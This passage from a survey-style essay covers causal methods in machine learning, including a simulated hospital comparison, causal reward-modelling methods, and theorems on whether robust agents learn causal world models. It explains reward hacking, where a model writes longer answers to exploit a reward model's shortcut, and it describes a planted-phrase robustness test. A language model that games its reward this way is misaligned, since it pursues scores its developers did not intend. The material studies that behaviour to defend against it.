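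Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the chosen task matters only if it predicts success on the real goal. They cite classifiers built on sparse features that failed when the data changed, edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and steering that became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In their view, identifiability theory can show in advance which assumption to check and what will go wrong if it is false.

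A pragmatist could answer that testing exposed these failures and that more varied tests would expose others. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly addresses the problem. They see their framework as a way to identify which changes in the data are likely to cause failures, but they leave it to future work to show that it can predict them in advance.

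## Can causal methods be built into the training of large models?

Tests can reveal that a trained model depends on a shortcut, but it would be better to train a model that doesn't. Nobody can draw a causal graph of everything a large language model writes about, so most attempts to do this work indirectly by editing the training data or adding penalties to the training objective. These methods have improved the accuracy of the reward models used to train chatbots by a few percentage points, though it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from anything causal.

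### Explicit and implicit methods

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the ICML conference, divides these methods into two kinds. An explicit method starts from a stated causal graph and trains the model to satisfy constraints derived from it. For example, if the graph has no arrow from a scanner's brand to a disease, the developer can remove the brand from the inputs. An implicit method encourages causal behaviour without a graph, by training on varied environments (as invariant risk minimisation does), editing examples, or favouring sparse solutions.

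Anyone can inspect and dispute an explicit causal graph, which helps when someone has to justify a decision. Implicit methods give weaker guarantees but can handle larger models and data sets. Binkyte and colleagues expect large models to rely mainly on implicit methods because they are too big and opaque for a full graph, though a developer could impose a small graph on one behaviour.

They argue that causal knowledge is most useful when a model has to meet several requirements at once. Fairness requires predictions to stay the same when a protected attribute changes, robustness when the environment changes, and privacy when one person's record is added or removed. Training a model for accuracy encourages it to use any predictive pattern in the data, including those the other requirements forbid. Applying one requirement everywhere can also do damage. Their example is Google's Gemini, where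 efforts to make generated images more diverse produced historically inaccurate ones. With a causal graph, a developer could block some causal paths and leave others open.

### A simulated hospital

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 6,000 patients at three hospitals. The task is to predict whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge. Age group affects a laboratory value and the type of insurance, and these are the main equations:

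lab value = 0.8 × age group + noise

readmission score = 1.5 × lab value + 1.5 × insurance type + 0.2 × age group + hospital policy + noise

Patients with a high enough score are readmitted. Each hospital's records also contain an artefact, such as a difference in imaging, that has no effect on readmission. The researchers treat the effect of age through the lab value as legitimate, and its direct effect and its effect through insurance as unfair. The graph shows these paths, but people have to decide which ones are fair.

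They compared five methods:

| Method | Inputs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Age, lab value, artefact, insurance | Ordinary logistic regression |
| Privacy | The same | Adds random noise to every input |
| Fairness | Lab value, artefact, insurance | Penalises any difference in average prediction between age groups |
| Partial (implicit) | Lab value, artefact, insurance | Replaces insurance with a value typical of the other age group, and trains on additional hospitals |
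| Explicit | Lab value, hospital | Uses the graph to drop age, insurance and the artefact |

The fairness penalty is a uniform constraint that makes the average predictions equal, so it also suppresses legitimate medical information, since age changes the readmission score by 1.2 through the lab value alone (0.8 × 1.5). The penalty reduced accuracy, and more of the remaining variation in the predictions came from the artefact. Adding noise to every input also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still partly infer a patient's insurance from the lab value.

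The explicit method ranked first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explanation. The partial method ranked second overall but first at the third hospital, which the researchers had left out of training for this test.

Three of the explicit method's four wins were certain in advance. The fairness score measures how much a prediction changes when someone switches the insurance type, which this method does not use. The explanation score measures how much of the variation in predictions comes from the lab value and the hospital, and the method uses only those two. For privacy, the attacker already knows the lab value, and the hospital has no connection with insurance, so the predictions reveal nothing more about insurance.

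The explicit method's higher accuracy is more surprising, because insurance does affect readmission in these equations and dropping it should lower accuracy. But only the explicit method received the hospital as an input, while the others had to infer it from the artefact, and this may have offset the loss.

The result at the third hospital shows a limit of the graph, which records that hospital policy matters but can't supply its value for a hospital with no data. Policy adds 0.2 and 0.8 to the score at the two training hospitals and −0.3 at the third. The partial method also had an advantage here, since it trained on four extra synthetic hospitals with different artefacts. Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a "stylized proof of concept". It uses one artificial system with one set of coefficients, and the explicit method had the true graph.

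### Separating quality from length

Language models offer a more practical test. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to score answers in line with their choices, and further training makes the language model produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually assumes

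P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and r₁ and r₂ are the scores. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the language model can exploit it, for example by writing longer answers that are no better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose the score is a × quality + b × length, and in every training pair the preferred answer is one unit better and one unit longer. The difference in scores is then a + b. A model that cares only about quality (a = 2, b = 0) and one that cares only about length (a = 0, b = 2) both predict the preferred answer with a probability of 88%. More pairs of the same kind cannot separate them, but two edited pairs can:

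| Added pair | Loss if only quality counts | Loss if only length counts |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different length, labelled a tie | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Same length, different quality, better one preferred | 0.13 | 0.69 |

This is counterfactual data augmentation. The difficulty is making the pairs, because a rewrite that shortens an answer usually changes something else as well. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to approximate them. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

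1. Ask a language model which qualities matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy.
2. Have it rewrite an existing answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible.
3. Add the original and the rewrite as a pair, with the better one preferred.
4. Attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them ties.
5. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original data.

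Step 4 doesn't require a list of the shortcuts. For example, two answers about photosynthesis are equally useless to someone who asked about tax, so a reward model that scores the longer one higher is penalized in training. However, a flexible network could learn to ignore length when answers are off topic and still reward longer answers when they are relevant.

### What the edited pairs achieved

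RewardBench, a standard test, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. These are Crome's results with Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that does not target particular qualities.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.26% | 97.21% | 96.28% |
| Difficult chat | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
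| Safety | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| Reasoning | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
| Average | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |

Most of Crome's improvement over RRM was in safety, and scores in both chat categories fell. Its average lead was 2.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.5 points with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether changes that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing, affected the rankings. In a version of the reward model that compares two answers directly, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Crome was more accurate to begin with, but its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, only slightly less than the 21.5% fall for RRM.

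Some of the gain may come from the model that writes the new answers. The direct-comparison version led RRM by 5.3 points when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, and by 2.6 points when the open 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 did. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence for the causal design. A comparison with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs written by Gemini would show how much the design adds.

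They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes. The proof assumes that the counterfactuals are perfect and that no relevant attribute affects an irrelevant one. Length violates the second assumption, because making an explanation clearer or more complete can make it longer.

### Penalising the shortcut directly

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the objective. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into groups by length and penalise differences in the distribution of scores between groups:

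minimise preference loss + λ × (sum of differences between the groups' score distributions)

The developer has to name the shortcut in advance. The penalty can also affect a reward model that is working properly. Suppose 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, and a perfect reward model scores good answers 1 and bad answers 0. The average score is then 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, so the penalty applies even though the model doesn't use length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues derive the penalty from a causal graph in which the part of an answer that length doesn't affect is also statistically independent of length, an assumption that may not hold for real answers. They also test a version that compares chosen answers only with other chosen ones, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. If people always choose the good answers, this version removes the penalty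 in the example.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small decoder to reconstruct a representation of the question from the answer, then uses the reconstruction error to adjust the reward model's training so that it favors answers that stay close to the question. The decoder distinguished original answers from versions rewritten in another style 87.7% of the time. It did not distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, so it measures relevance rather than general quality.

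This causes problems with harmful requests, because a refusal to explain how to make a weapon may barely address the question, while a dangerous answer addresses it directly. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the adjustment off when the preferred answer looks much less relevant than the rejected one.

They report that RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83% with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Their ordinary reward model was 4 points better than the one in Srivastava and colleagues' table. Both teams started from the same language model but used different training data. The gap between the two baselines is about as large as the gains, so the papers' results can't be ranked against each other.

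### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. The model computes its score from the causal part alone. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. It must still be possible to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together.

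They tested the method, CausalRM, on Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also change the representation, InfoRM by compressing it. The first four rows show how often each reward model ranked a pair correctly:

| Test | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as training | 67.9% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
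| Mathematics, new sources | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, same source | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, new sources | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Points lost to a planted shortcut (dialogue, same source) | 11.4 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

Despite its better averages, CausalRM did worse on some tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 58.4% and the ordinary reward model 60.2%. The gains carried over to the language models trained with these rewards. The one trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of mathematics questions from the training sources correctly, compared with 72.5% for GoalRM and 67.8% for the ordinary reward model.

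The last row is the most direct test of robustness. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. CausalRM lost much less accuracy than the others, but the test covers only one simple shortcut.

### Changing other parts of training

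Developers can also use causal methods outside reward models, and Binkyte and colleagues describe options for pretraining and fine-tuning. During pretraining, developers can add edited texts that break a misleading correlation. During fine-tuning, they can require the output to change, or stay the same, when they edit the input. For example, replacing "he" with "she" in a request for a recommendation letter should not change how strongly the letter recommends the person. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) builds a similar comparison into the reward, so that fine-tuning optimises accuracy and causal consistency together.

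Reinforcement learning seems a natural place for causal methods, because the system, called an agent, takes actions and observes the results. An agent that chooses its own actions can avoid much of the confounding in old records. An agent that learned only from the first hospital's file, without the severity column, would stop giving a drug that works. Assigning the drug at random for a while would correct the mistake.

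da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, built 11 small test environments for problems such as hidden confounding, including versions of blackjack and of balancing a pole on a cart, and four causal algorithms. One algorithm removed at least 99.8% of the performance gap caused by a misleading feature, but it ignores such features by design. This confirms that removing a known shortcut works, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

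A causal graph can also reduce the amount an agent has to learn. Suppose ten yes-or-no variables describe a patient, and the agent has two possible actions. Without a graph, predicting the patient's next state requires about 2.1 million probabilities. If each variable depends only on the action and two earlier variables, 80 are enough. This reduction matters most when data are scarce, as in a health app that can send each person only a few messages a day. But if the graph leaves out a real influence, the agent may never learn about it.

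In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss this trade-off for systems that interact with people. They suggest using causal graphs to simplify what the agent learns and to construct early rewards when the real goal, such as heart health, takes months to measure. The developers of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, drew a causal graph while preparing its fifth deployment. Yet as of January 2026, Gazi and colleagues knew of no deployed algorithm that learned online and explicitly used a causal graph to learn faster.

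### Obstacles

Binkyte and colleagues say the main limitation of explicit methods is that they rely on causal knowledge, usually in the form of a graph. The full graph is rarely available. Experts disagree, discovery algorithms make mistakes, and a wrong graph can lead a developer to block a useful path or keep a harmful one. Implicit methods do not require a graph, but they still need data from environments where the spurious correlation varies. For example, if people in every country prefer longer answers, collecting preferences from more countries will not expose length as a shortcut.

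Large models also store several concepts in the same activations, so changing one concept internally may change others. Developers can constrain the outputs instead, as in the recommendation-letter example, but this doesn't show whether the internal representation is causal.

Data from real interventions are scarce and expensive, especially in the quantities needed for pretraining. Synthetic counterfactuals are cheaper, but they reproduce the mistakes of the model that generates them.

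Causal training also takes more computation, because every counterfactual has to be generated and run through the model. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, reduces the computation needed for updates, but the counterfactuals still have to be generated.

Most benchmarks measure accuracy on ordinary data, where a model can score well by using the shortcuts that causal training is meant to remove. The reward-model studies are partial exceptions because they include reworded answers and planted phrases.

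### Do implicit methods deserve the name?

A method can be causal without a full graph if it uses information about what an intervention would change. Counterfactual augmentation does this when it labels two answers of equal quality but different length as a tie. The label encodes the assumption that length does not affect an answer's value, which amounts to deleting one arrow from the causal graph. This assumption may be wrong, since a reader may want a short answer, but it adds information that the original preferences lack. The partial method in the hospital simulation also used causal knowledge, because its designers knew that insurance was a proxy for age.

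The case for CausalRM is weaker. It learns from a single set of preferences, without edited pairs or separate environments, so nothing in its data distinguishes a cause of quality from a reliable shortcut. If people usually prefer longer answers, length predicts their preferences. Training then pushes length out of the "non-causal" part of the representation, which is not supposed to predict preferences, and the reconstruction requirement favours storing it in the "causal" part. The method's good results on the planted phrase must therefore have another explanation, possibly compression, since InfoRM also compresses its representation and lost less accuracy than the ordinary reward model.

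An earlier version of *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025), by Binkyte and colleagues, uses an even broader definition that includes networks designed to separate hidden factors, especially when they are trained on interventional data. Without such data or some other assumption, the theorem by Locatello and colleagues applies, and the factors these networks find may not be the real ones.

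Researchers can test a trained reward model by intervention, whether or not its training method is called causal. They could have people write pairs of answers that differ only in length, keep these pairs out of training, and measure how much the model's score changes within each pair. A small change would show that length has little effect on the score for those pairs. To show that a causal idea in the training was responsible, they would also need to compare the model with a second one trained on the same amount of new data without that idea.

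## Do large models learn cause and effect without causal methods?

Crome's edited answers and the hospital simulation's causal graph are both ways of deliberately adding causal information. This would be unnecessary if a large enough model, trained in the ordinary way on enough varied data, learned whatever causal knowledge it needed. Theorems published since 2024 show that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned such knowledge, but they don't show that any existing system is that adaptable. Language models can recall many causal facts and sometimes work out the consequences of a causal model given in the prompt, though they still often make mistakes. There is much less evidence that they can find causes in new data.

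### The argument from scale

The argument that large models don't need causal methods could mean either that they can manage without causal knowledge or that they learn it through ordinary training. Recent experience partly supports the argument. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) notes that agents with no explicit causal model have adapted to a wide range of tasks and environments. Neural networks can exploit many regularities besides causal ones, and these may be enough for good decisions in many real settings. On DomainBed, ordinary training matched the specialised methods, and more varied data can provide some of the benefits of a causal method.

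The main argument against relying on scale is identifiability. Binkyte and colleagues argue that observational data alone cannot in general separate spurious relations from stable ones, whatever the model's size. For example, if the first hospital's records lacked the severity column, even a trillion-parameter model could not learn from them alone that the drug helps. Binkyte and colleagues accept, however, that statistical methods may be enough when a model has to withstand only one known kind of change.

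This argument is weaker when the training data include more than observations. Web text contains reports of experiments, and an agent that learns by trial and error runs its own. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the training data contain the evidence needed to answer a particular causal question.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision, with a payoff that depends on the decision and on the agent's surroundings. Someone changes the surroundings and tells the agent what changed. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its choices are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If its payoff falls slightly short of the best possible, its choices give an approximate causal model. When this shortfall, called regret, is small, the model's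 errors grow in proportion to it. The approximate graph may also lack arrows for weak effects.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The variables have finitely many values, form a graph without cycles and include every common cause. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
- The decision does not affect the surroundings, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather.
- The best decision depends on how the surroundings behave.
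- The agent has low regret after every local intervention, which changes a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of these interventions.
- The probabilities are not finely tuned. For example, a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but never its average would leave no trace in the agent's choices.

Whoever extracts the causal model also has to know the list of variables and the payoff. The method relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a lawn is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, and an agent wins one point for correctly betting whether it is wet. An experimenter who doesn't know these figures could find the first one as follows:

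1. Announce a lottery. With probability q, someone makes it rain. Otherwise, someone covers the lawn and keeps it dry.
2. Ask the agent for a bet. "Wet" wins with probability 0.9q, and "dry" wins with probability 1 − 0.9q.
3. Raise q from 0 to 1 and note where the agent switches from "dry" to "wet". The two bets are equally good when 0.9q = 0.5, so a perfect agent switches at q = 0.556.
4. Calculate 1/(2 × 0.556), which gives 0.9.

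In another lottery, someone prevents rain with probability q and otherwise hoses the lawn. The agent now switches from "wet" to "dry" at q = 0.625, which shows that the lawn is wet 20% of the time without rain. Since making or preventing rain changes how often the lawn is wet, the graph has an arrow from rain to wetness. A lottery that doesn't affect the rain would show that the lawn is wet on 41% of all days, which implies that it rains on 30% of them, even though the agent never bets on rain.

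An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 points might switch anywhere between q = 0.50 and q = 0.61, so the experimenter's estimate of the 90% figure would lie between 82% and 100%. Richens and Everitt recovered causal models from agents' choices in simulations, but the simulations had only two hidden variables.

### What the theorem does not show

The condition is very demanding because it covers changes to every variable that matters, including ones the agent's designers never considered. No one appears to have shown that an existing system meets it, and a classifier that labels a cow on a beach as "seashore" does not. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer changes to still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph.

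The theorem also gives a reason to doubt that scale is enough. Suppose a disease and a symptom tend to occur together, and the training data show only how often. A pill that removes the symptom prevents the disease only if the symptom causes it. Such data generally can't show whether it does, so no training method can guarantee good predictions about patients who take the pill. Training across many environments favours agents with a causal model, but Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn that model if its data do not identify it.

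A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, welcomes the result but objects to the term "world model" because it implies that the agent has an internal representation of the world and uses it, whereas the theorem concerns only behaviour. In principle, an enormous table listing the best bet for every lottery would satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore shows that the causal information can be recovered from the agent's choices, but not how the agent makes them. The term is also used loosely well beyond this paper. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to predictors, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as containing a world model.

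The same post calls it unnatural that the agent is told about each intervention, when real agents have to notice changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent that adapts without being told could also adapt if it were told, by ignoring the message, so the theorem covers both kinds of agent. But the objection does show why the condition is hard to meet in practice, since an agent that cannot see the lawn cannot discover that someone has covered it.

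Extracting the causal model from a large system would be difficult even if the system met the condition. The experimenter would need a list of the relevant variables, and nobody has one for everything a language model deals with. The experimenter would also have to describe or stage many interventions on each variable and record the system's choices.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes one of the theorem's assumptions and extends it to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products.

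### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue new goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows the current one and can eventually reach any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between such sequences.

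Suppose the agent succeeds at every goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a machine starts 70% of the time when the agent presses its button. The agent can either turn left and aim for at most k starts in ten presses, or turn right and aim for more than k. Turning right is better when k is 6, with a 65% chance of success, but turning left is better when k is 7, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches between 6 and 7, which shows that the machine starts about 70% of the time. More presses would give a more precise estimate.

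For this machine, the formula limits the error to 0.065 if the agent is perfect at goals of up to 101 steps. The limit is the same for an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent at goals of up to 1,001 steps. An agent with modest success at very long tasks must therefore have learned its environment accurately. The result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

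The method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. Good average performance may therefore be enough for the method to work in practice, at least in an environment this small.

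The theorem implies that a general agent must learn a model of its world. Richens and colleagues contrast this result with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that agents can act intelligently without representing the world, because the world is its own best model. If Richens and colleagues are right, building an agent that can handle many long tasks is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. The theorem doesn't settle whether ordinary training can do both.

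An agent that can pursue new goals may know little about what causes what. Suppose a switch turns on a fan and a lamp at the same moment. An agent can predict what the switch will do, and plan accordingly, without knowing whether the fan's circuit powers the lamp. It needs to know this only if someone removes the fan. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

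*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. An agent that randomises must still succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices give a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also requires competence only at far simpler goals, which combine two sequences of starts and failures, whereas the goal of "at most seven starts in ten presses" covers 968. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents further theorems of this kind.

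### What a model can learn from text

A language model trained on text can learn from experiments that other people ran, though it runs none itself during training. For example, a sentence might report that in a randomised trial, 70% of patients recovered with a drug and 55% without it. That sentence contains the information missing from the first hospital's records. A model that has learned it could give better advice than one trained on a million of those records.

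However, ordinary pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If a thousand articles repeat the misleading raw comparison and one reports the trial, the best prediction of the next article may well be the wrong claim. A model can do better if it has also learned to weight trials more heavily than raw comparisons. But it cannot learn from text the effect of a drug that nobody has tested or written about.

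Matej Zečević and colleagues gave the sceptical view its name in their 2023 paper *Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal*. Sceptics object that a model can repeat the causal facts in its training text without being able to infer them. It may answer that altitude affects temperature because many people have written this, and that answer would not show how it would handle two unfamiliar variables.

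Some evidence suggests that a network can learn more from prediction than phrases to repeat. In a 2022 experiment described by Richens and Everitt, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training data. But Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves so far fully determine the board, whereas a news article leaves out most of what caused the events it describes.

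### Recalling, computing and finding

People use "causal reasoning" for at least three abilities, and each needs a different test:

| Ability | Example | What could make a test misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling causal facts | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Treating a correct answer as evidence of inference |
| Computing answers from a given causal model | According to these equations, how many patients would recover if everyone took the drug? | Familiar names that suggest the answer |
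| Finding causes in new data | Which columns of this table affect which others? | Familiar names, or a graph that is already online |

Language models are clearly useful for recall, at least on well-studied subjects, which is why researchers consult them about causal graphs. By 2023 they were already achieving the best results on some causal benchmarks, though Richens and Everitt note that researchers disagreed about whether this involved real causal reasoning.

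Two early benchmarks by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, CLadder and Corr2Cause (both 2023), were designed to test inference. In CLadder, a model reads a description of a causal graph and some probabilities, then answers questions about associations, interventions or counterfactuals. In Corr2Cause, it is told which variables are correlated and which are independent, then decides whether a causal claim follows, which may require recognising a collider from its pattern of correlations. The models of that time had difficulty with such questions, but those results are little evidence of how well the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 can answer them.

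### Training on causal simulators

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) tested whether newer models can compute the answers. The researchers had GPT-5 write small causal systems as Python programs, adding one variable at a time until each system had ten. In one set, the variables had meaningless four-letter names so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and in another they had medical names. The prompt contained the whole program, and the model had to predict the value of every variable after an intervention or a counterfactual change. The researchers checked the answer by running the program.

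Some counterfactual questions have more than one valid answer. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or an electrical fault, and we know only that there was smoke and the alarm sounded. Without the smoke, the alarm would have sounded only if there was also a fault, and we don't know whether there was. In such cases, Astorga and colleagues accept any outcome that fits the observations.

They also trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, on systems with meaningless names. The model attempted many questions, and they fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer. They started with systems of two variables and moved on to four, six and eight. This order worked better than using only small or only large systems with the same number of questions. These are the shares of questions that each model answered correctly in one attempt:

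| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 14.73% | 18.26% |
| The same model after training | 39.18% | 31.07% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.48% | 28.90% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 25.83% | 39.59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.73% | 60.88% |

Training on simulators raised the small model's score by 24 points on systems with meaningless names and by 13 points on medical systems, which were not in its training data. It also improved results on systems described in ordinary language and on problems from other sources. But Qwen3, a newer model without this training, did better on the medical systems. Both simulator training and general progress helped, and the table does not show that either can replace the other.

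GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions that used meaningless names. Its higher score on medical systems might mean that familiar names helped, or that those systems were easier. The scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of causal understanding. One wrong value among ten makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that understands what an intervention does could still fail by making a calculation error. If it could run code, it could answer an intervention question by changing one line of the program.

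Most causal knowledge is written in ordinary language, so a model would first have to turn it into a program. Astorga and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to do this for a standard scale doctors use to rate stroke severity. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it built the program one variable at a time, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once.

The 7-billion-parameter model also improved about as much when trained on systems it generated itself as on systems generated by GPT-5. Developers can therefore produce large amounts of practice material cheaply. A model learns from this material how to work out what follows from a set of equations, but the material contains no new information about which equations describe the real world. Astorga and colleagues also caution that better results in several settings do not guarantee that the model has learned causal mechanisms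 that hold everywhere.

None of these questions tests whether a model can find causes, because the prompt already contains the causal model. A fair test would provide new data with meaningless column names and check the causal graph the model produces against experimental results. A capable language model with access to a computer might do well by running PC or FoundCause on the data, but it would then be using causal methods and face the same limits on what the data can identify.

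### Correct answers and robust behaviour

A model that answers causal questions correctly will not necessarily behave robustly. Yang and colleagues' ordinary reward model learned to rely on the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:", even though the language model it was built from would probably have answered no if asked whether this phrase makes an answer better.

Conversely, an agent could adapt well without being able to explain anything, since the theorems by Richens and his colleagues concern only what an agent does. The agent that bets on the lawn shows through its choices that rain wets the grass 90% of the time, even if it can't say so.

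Researchers could give a model the records of a simulated hospital, then test both how well it estimates a drug's effect and how well it chooses treatments for new patients. They could then change how severe the cases are or how doctors assign the drug, and see whether the model's choices remain good. A model might correctly estimate that the drug raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points and still withhold it because most treated patients in the records were severely ill.
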